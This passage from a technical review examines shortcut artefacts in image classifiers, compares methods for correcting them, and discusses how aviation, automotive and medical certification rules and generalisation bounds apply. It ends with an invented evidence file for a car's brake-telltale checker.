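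Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, and several results match those in the 2025 paper on counterexamples, so the comparison is not an independent confirmation. The scores are also uncertain. On the symmetric tissue images, both papers report an uncorrected score of 55.3%, but DFR raised it to 71.9% in the earlier paper and 63.2% in the later one, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

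The methods also differ in how much computation and tuning they need. DFR usually needed only a few passes through its small balanced set. P-ClArC took a minute or two once its settings were fixed, and Group DRO took up to two hours. RR-ClArC has more settings to tune, and small changes in them had a strong effect. CFKD required the most computation because it generates thousands of images.

### When artefact labels are few or missing

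Developers rarely have correct artefact labels. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their attribution maps. In four of the nine tests, including one of the two with copyright tags, they could not get usable labels.

The rare groups were the hardest to identify. In the symmetric tag dataset, ten unsmiling people had a dark tag. SpRAy put 30 portraits in this group, but only six belonged there. In the tissue images, SpRAy sometimes found a different artefact, a black bar that appeared in only one class. Finding the bar could be useful in an audit, but it did not provide the labels for the hospital colours.

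With these labels, RR-ClArC's group average on the symmetric tag dataset fell from 68.7% to 57.0%, and P-ClArC's from 65.9% to 64.6%. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8%, below the 72.5% of the uncorrected network. Correction with poor labels can therefore make a network worse. CFKD's results did not change, because it uses no artefact labels.

Even with correct labels, two validation images per rare group are too few to choose between corrected networks. A symmetric dataset has two rare groups, so only four validation images come from them. A network that guesses on these images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. Among 20 such networks with independent errors, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right, and the developer may well select it. In Delzer and Bender's tests, P-ClArC scored 76.6% on the follicles with the settings that did best in validation.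 Another way of calculating the artefact direction would have given 81.1%, but this was not apparent from the validation images.

Alavi's experiments also suggest that methods based on group labels work less well when groups are very small. In the bird photographs, where the groups were larger, Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 85.6%, and DFR raised it to 89.6%. In the pictures of cats and dogs, where the rarest combinations of four artefacts hardly occurred in the training data, the two methods reached only 34.4% and 43.6%, while retraining on edited images reached 71.3%.

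### Several shortcuts at once

All the tests in Delzer and Bender's comparison treat one artefact at a time. A real image may contain several, and correcting one can make another more harmful. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* showed this with car pictures that had two planted shortcuts, the background and an object next to the car. It also showed this with several shortcuts in ImageNet, including the watermark that had lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 percentage points. The problem affected many network designs and training methods, including methods meant to prevent shortcuts. The paper proposes an ensemble of last layers as a remedy.

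Alavi offers an explanation based on a simple model that adds up contributions to the correct class's score and gives the right answer if the total is positive. Suppose the true feature contributes 2. The background adds 3 if it matches the class and subtracts 3 if it doesn't, and a watermark adds or subtracts 2.5.

| Picture | No correction | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
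| Both match the class | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Both mislead | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Before any correction, the network fails only when the watermark and the background are both misleading. After the developer corrects the network's reliance on the background, the network also fails when only the watermark is misleading, because the watermark has the same weight as before and the background no longer counteracts it.

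The lowest score still improves, from −3.5 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that in this model the worst group's accuracy never falls as the developer corrects more shortcuts. The developer doesn't need to correct them all if the true feature outweighs those that remain. If the watermark contributed only 1.5, correcting the background would be enough, because the lowest score would be 0.5.

In the bird photographs, correcting the network for one artefact lowered its accuracy on pictures where only the other was misleading. The background matched the kind of bird in 95% of the training pictures, and a translucent watermark matched it in 90%. Correcting only for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where just the watermark was misleading, and correcting only for the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where just the background was. Accuracy on the worst-performing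 group of pictures still rose, from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background corrected, 85.8% with the watermark corrected and 98.2% with both.

A larger test with eight planted artefacts showed no sign that correcting a network's reliance on some artefacts reduces its reliance on others. After Alavi corrected for four of them, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 percentage points on pictures where the only misleading artefacts were some of the other four. A developer who corrects a network's reliance on a display's logos and text overlays therefore shouldn't expect the network to become less sensitive to compression traces.

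The additive model does not explain every case. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a correction method for transformers, reports that combining a strong shortcut with a weak one can produce results that fall between those of either shortcut alone. It suggests that the network may rely less on the strong shortcut when the weak one is also present, but states that the effect of such interactions is unknown.

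Alavi corrected the networks by retraining them on edited images, so the results also depend on the quality of the edits. In one test with the bird photographs, 5% of the edited pictures showed the wrong kind of bird but kept the original label. When only the background was corrected, these errors lowered the worst group's accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In a check of 50 edits of this type, all were bad, so checking a small sample by hand can prevent the damage.

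Edits from an image generator were less effective than exact edits, with accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs reaching 78.9% instead of about 98%. The generator rarely damaged the birds, but in the tests with exact reference edits, only 14% to 43% of its accepted edits changed the background to the other type. Alavi discloses extensive use of AI tools for the proofs and experiments, and independent replication would make the findings more secure.

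## What certification requires and what evidence meets it

A developer who has corrected a network still has to convince an authority that it is safe to use. Aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices have separate rules, which usually cover artefacts under broader requirements, such as those on data quality, operating conditions or robustness.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper is guidance for companies applying for approval and is not yet binding. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA does not currently accept networks that keep learning in service.

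The paper comes closest to naming artefacts in its list of ways to clean data, which includes cropping an image to remove irrelevant information. It also tells applicants to look for errors that arise when they use one camera in development and another in operation, or collect all their data from a single source. They must be able to trace every image to its origin and reproduce each processing step, which would help them find the tool that added a mark. After any transformation, they have to check that the data still meet the quality requirements, and this check could cover the traces left by black boxes and inpainting.

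For safety-related systems, the test data must share no data points with the training data. This rule does not exclude a shared artefact, because two sets of entirely different images can carry the same logo. The separate requirement that the data represent the operating conditions has to cover that case. EASA suggests dividing the range of conditions into cells and counting the data in each one. If a developer includes overlays among the conditions but counts all classes together, the data could still look complete. Counting each class separately will reveal a possible shortcut as an empty cell, such as "faulty telltale, no logo".

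The binding rules are still in preparation. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that in November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, with consultation due to close in February 2026. EASA (2026) then released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds further learning methods and more autonomous systems, and took comments until 12 August. In September 2026, EASA still presented both documents as proposals.

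The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. Two aviation standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, are preparing it jointly. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the supporting information as due in June 2027. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) explains that the first edition will focus on less critical uses of networks trained on labelled examples, so it may offer little help with the most critical cockpit displays.

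In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to gain experience with individual applicants before it writes detailed guidance. It supports a framework with three general properties. "Intent" means that the specified behaviour is what people want. "Correctness" means that the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means that any part of the system not needed for the specified behaviour does no unacceptable harm. A learned response to a watermark is an unneeded part, so innocuity describes the problem more directly than a general demand for good data. The framework leaves applicants to propose suitable evidence.

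### Road vehicles, medical devices and the AI Act

The standards for road vehicles separate hazards by their cause. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory error that corrupts an icon. A network that has learned a shortcut does not malfunction in this sense, because it computes exactly what it learned in training. Its mistakes fit better under ISO 21448, which deals with functions that work as built but are inadequate for some situations. An overlay that makes a checker accept a missing brake warning would be a "triggering condition", the standard's term for circumstances that expose such a weakness. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both standards and adds guidance specific to AI, including how to handle datasets and how to argue that an AI system is safe.

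In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled software in medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe where their data come from and report performance for relevant subgroups. A manufacturer could treat each hospital or scanner model as a subgroup. The results would show the effect of a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark only if the manufacturer had recorded which images contained one.

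Two articles of the EU's AI Act bear on artefacts in high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and requires providers to examine the data for certain biases. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against manipulated training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. A hospital marker that appears in the images by accident therefore falls mainly under Article 10, while a deliberately planted trigger falls mainly under Article 15.

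These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, according to a Council of the European Union document. An amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act applies to aircraft separately, through aviation law, and EASA's proposal of November 2025 is meant to carry the Act's requirements into that law.

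### Explanations or statistical guarantees

Aviation developers disagree about which evidence should matter most. One proposal is to examine the network's internal workings. ZAL's *Alexa, land the plane!* describes a project by a German aviation research centre that began in 2021 and aimed to make networks certifiable through a "structural inspection". The inspection includes heat maps, a form of attribution map, which could expose faults such as a network using an image's caption. The planned test case was a program that finds landing sites for drones. The article gives no results.

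The opposing argument starts from DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, under which developers trace each piece of code to a requirement. Developers cannot trace individual weights in a neural network this way. In its short video *Explainable AI* (2022), Daedalean argues that explanations will not solve this problem. It proposes showing statistically that a network generalises, meaning it performs as well on new images as it did in development, and measuring the "domain gaps" between test conditions and real ones.

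Daedalean develops flight control software that uses neural networks, so it has a commercial interest in which kinds of evidence the authorities accept. It also co-wrote the two *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* reports with EASA, so the reports' support for statistical guarantees does not independently confirm the company's argument. Neither report dismisses explanations, and the second, by Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), aims to identify gaps in the statistical approach that explanations might fill.

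EASA's concept paper requires applicants to provide measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform in operation, and its chapter on AI assurance has a section on explainability.

The false alarms and misses in the earlier tests of attribution maps support Daedalean's doubts, at least about heat maps, which also give no error rate. But a heat map can point to a caption or logo that nobody suspected, which an accuracy figure can't do. In a certification case, a heat map should therefore be grounds for adding an artefact to the list of possible problems, but never for removing one.

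### What a generalisation bound leaves out

The limits that EASA requires are called generalisation bounds. They concern the gap G between the error rate in development and the error rate in operation:

G = | error in operation − error in development |

A bound on the gap G has the form "G is less than ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ", for example "G is less than 2 percentage points with 95% confidence".

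One classical bound depends on the number of training images n and on the VC dimension d. This is the size of the largest set of examples that a type of model can divide into two classes in every possible way:

G < √( (d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

A simple model with d = 1,000, trained on a million images, has a bound of about 9 percentage points at 95% confidence. A model with d = 10 million has a bound of 23 points even when trained on a billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for neural networks.

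A developer can get a much tighter bound from a large test set that played no part in training. The complexity of the network then no longer matters. A standard formula for a network fixed before the test is:

G < √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of test images, and the test-set error replaces the error in development. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one.

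Both bounds assume that the images come from the conditions in which the network will operate. Suppose a developer generates images of faulty telltales with a program that prints a small frame counter in the corner of each one. The images of correct telltales have no counter. A network that rejects exactly the images with a counter makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, so the formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% on its error rate. The network then accepts every faulty telltale in the car, where no counter appears.

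The calculation contains no mistake. It describes the network's performance on pictures like those in the test, and faulty telltales in the car are different. To cover the car, the developer has to add a term for this difference:

error on faults in the car ≤ bound for faults in the test + distance between the two sources

The share of pictures that have a particular property can differ between the sources, and the distance is the largest such difference for any property. In the example, all of the faulty test pictures have a counter and none of those in the car do, so the distance is 1 and the formula no longer guarantees anything. A counter of only a few pixels is enough to cause this, even though the average brightness of pictures from each source would be almost the same.

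Cima and colleagues state the assumption openly, calling a match between the input data and the expected distribution an essential prerequisite for a performance guarantee. Daedalean's term "domain gap" refers to a mismatch between the two. EASA also describes a program that checks whether a dataset comes from the expected distribution. Such a program could detect the counter if the developer gave it pictures from the car. If it were trained on the development pictures, it would classify the counter as normal.

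Good pictures from real operation can be scarce. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a network that finds airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera. It covers certification for the network's least critical use, reading signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. The researchers used 500 images from a flight simulator, 30% of them for testing, and about 50 frames from public videos of real aircraft. The simulator could have left the same artefacts in both the training and test images, so only the real frames could check whether the network relied on them. Even if the network made no errors on 50 frames, its true error rate could be almost 6%. The researchers later trained the network further on the real frames, so those frames can't serve as an independent test of the final version.

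Statistical evidence is the better basis for a claim about error rates, but only when the test images come from the finished product's display chain. A paired test can then directly measure the effect of each known artefact.

### An evidence file for a telltale checker

The following example concerns an imaginary network that checks the brake-failure telltale on a car's instrument display. The figures are invented.

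The file describes the hazard first. The checker accepts a picture in which the telltale should be on but is missing or unreadable, and the driver continues with failing brakes. In the opposite error, the checker rejects a correct telltale and the display switches to a plain text warning. This is less dangerous, but drivers may stop trusting a display that does it often. The developer allows any single artefact to change at most 0.1% of decisions in either direction.

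A separate limit has to cover false alarms in ordinary driving. At 60 frames per second, the checker processes 216,000 frames an hour. A false alarm on 0.1% of them would mean 216 false alarms an hour. Averaging over several frames, as the telltale monitor can do, would remove only the scattered false alarms.

The next part lists everything that could appear in the pictures besides the telltale and its normal background. The developer's list has 40 entries. Some come from the product's software, such as notification banners and the map supplier's logo, and others from the display chain, such as compression traces and the integrity watermark. The frame counter comes from a development tool and would be easy to forget because it never appears in the finished car.

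An audit of the training data then shows how often each entry occurs in each class. This table gives four of the results.

| Possible artefact | Share of correct telltales | Share of faulty telltales |
|---|---|---|
| Frame counter | 0% | 90% |
| Compression traces | 20% | 60% |
| Map supplier's logo | 30% | 30% |
| Integrity watermark | 100% | 100% |

The counter and the compression traces could serve as shortcuts, but the watermark can't. The developer still has to test the network on images without the watermark, in case a later design takes the images from an earlier point in the display chain.

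Paired tests show which artefacts the trained network uses. Each row in the next table is based on 3,000 pairs, and the last column gives the results after a first correction.

| Change to the picture | Counted change in the answer | First network | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter removed from faulty telltales | rejected to accepted | 28% | 0% |
| Counter added to correct telltales | accepted to rejected | 40% | 0% |
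| Compression traces removed from faulty telltales | rejected to accepted | 2% | 0% |
| Logo added to faulty telltales | rejected to accepted | 0% | 0.3% |

To correct this, the developer recreates the faulty pictures without the counter, compresses the same share of each class and retrains the network. This solves the original problems, but the new network accepts some faulty telltales when the logo is behind them. A retest that covered only the counter and compression would have missed this. The developer adds more pictures of faulty telltales over the logo to the training data and retrains again.

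The developer has already used the test pictures to make two decisions about the network. EASA warns that reworking the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, so the final test needs new pictures. Software can draw these easily, but recordings from real cars are harder to replace, so the developer should keep some unused until the final test.

The final test covers all 40 entries in both directions, which makes 80 separate rates. To show with 95% confidence that all of them are below 0.1%, the developer needs about 7,400 independent pairs for each rate, or about 592,000 in total, and no answer may change in any pair. A network that takes 5 milliseconds per picture can process them in less than two hours.

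The developer has to run this test on the version of the network that goes into the car. Engineers often shrink a network to fit it on a small processor, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits. EASA requires applicants to assess how such steps affect the network's behaviour. The file also includes an ordinary accuracy test on recordings from the finished display, with separate results for correct and faulty telltales.

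The amount of evidence required depends on how the network is used. An engineer might use the same network in the laboratory to look for faults in pictures of a new cockpit display. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that a tool may need no qualification of its own if its output is fully and independently verified. If engineers rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Reviewing only the pictures that the network rejects would not be full verification, because nobody would see the faults it missed.

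### Monitoring the checker in use

The paired tests cover only the 40 listed artefacts, in the settings the developer tried. A runtime monitor, which checks the conditions while the system is running, can limit the damage from other artefacts.

The simplest monitor checks the display's software configuration instead of the image. An ordinary program can read the active overlays and the font and video encoder versions from the display software and compare them with the tested combinations. If the current combination is untested, the car stops relying on the network and uses another safeguard, such as a checksum of the telltale layer or a separate warning lamp. Developers can certify this program by conventional methods because it contains no neural network.

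It can't recognise a problem that the software doesn't detect, such as a banner drawn in the wrong place. An anomaly detector could look for unfamiliar pictures before the network classifies them. Luettig and colleagues use this order in a system that identifies aircraft lamps by their electrical behaviour. One network checks whether the measurements resemble those of a known lamp. If they do, a second network names the type. The check comes first because the system could cause a fire if it treated another component as a lamp. For telltales, such a detector would be useful but weak on its own, since anomaly detectors can also accept pictures with a foreign overlay.

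EASA suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will notice declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A developer can notice some of these problems by logging rejected telltales. If rejections become ten times as frequent after a software update, the developer has a reason to investigate. But the log doesn't record faults that the checker accepts. To find those, the display can regularly draw a faulty telltale, with the current overlays, in off-screen memory and confirm that the checker rejects it.

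### When the display changes

Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* that engineers freeze a network before its final qualification, and that any later change to it reopens the whole process. This rule is too narrow for a display, because a new font can alter every picture the checker receives without changing the network. The developer's change procedure therefore also has to cover the display software and the video chain.

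| Change | Does the network change? | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New font or language | No | Update the list and run paired tests wherever the text can reach a telltale |
| New overlay | No | Test it alone and with the overlays that can appear beside it |
| New video encoding | No | Record new pictures from the display and repeat all tests |
| Retrained or compressed network | Yes | Repeat all tests with new pictures |

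The FDA allows medical device manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what effects they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications. The same approach could work for the telltale checker. A plan could allow new languages if the developer tests them in the agreed way and finds that the checker's answers stay the same. A new video encoder would still need a new review.
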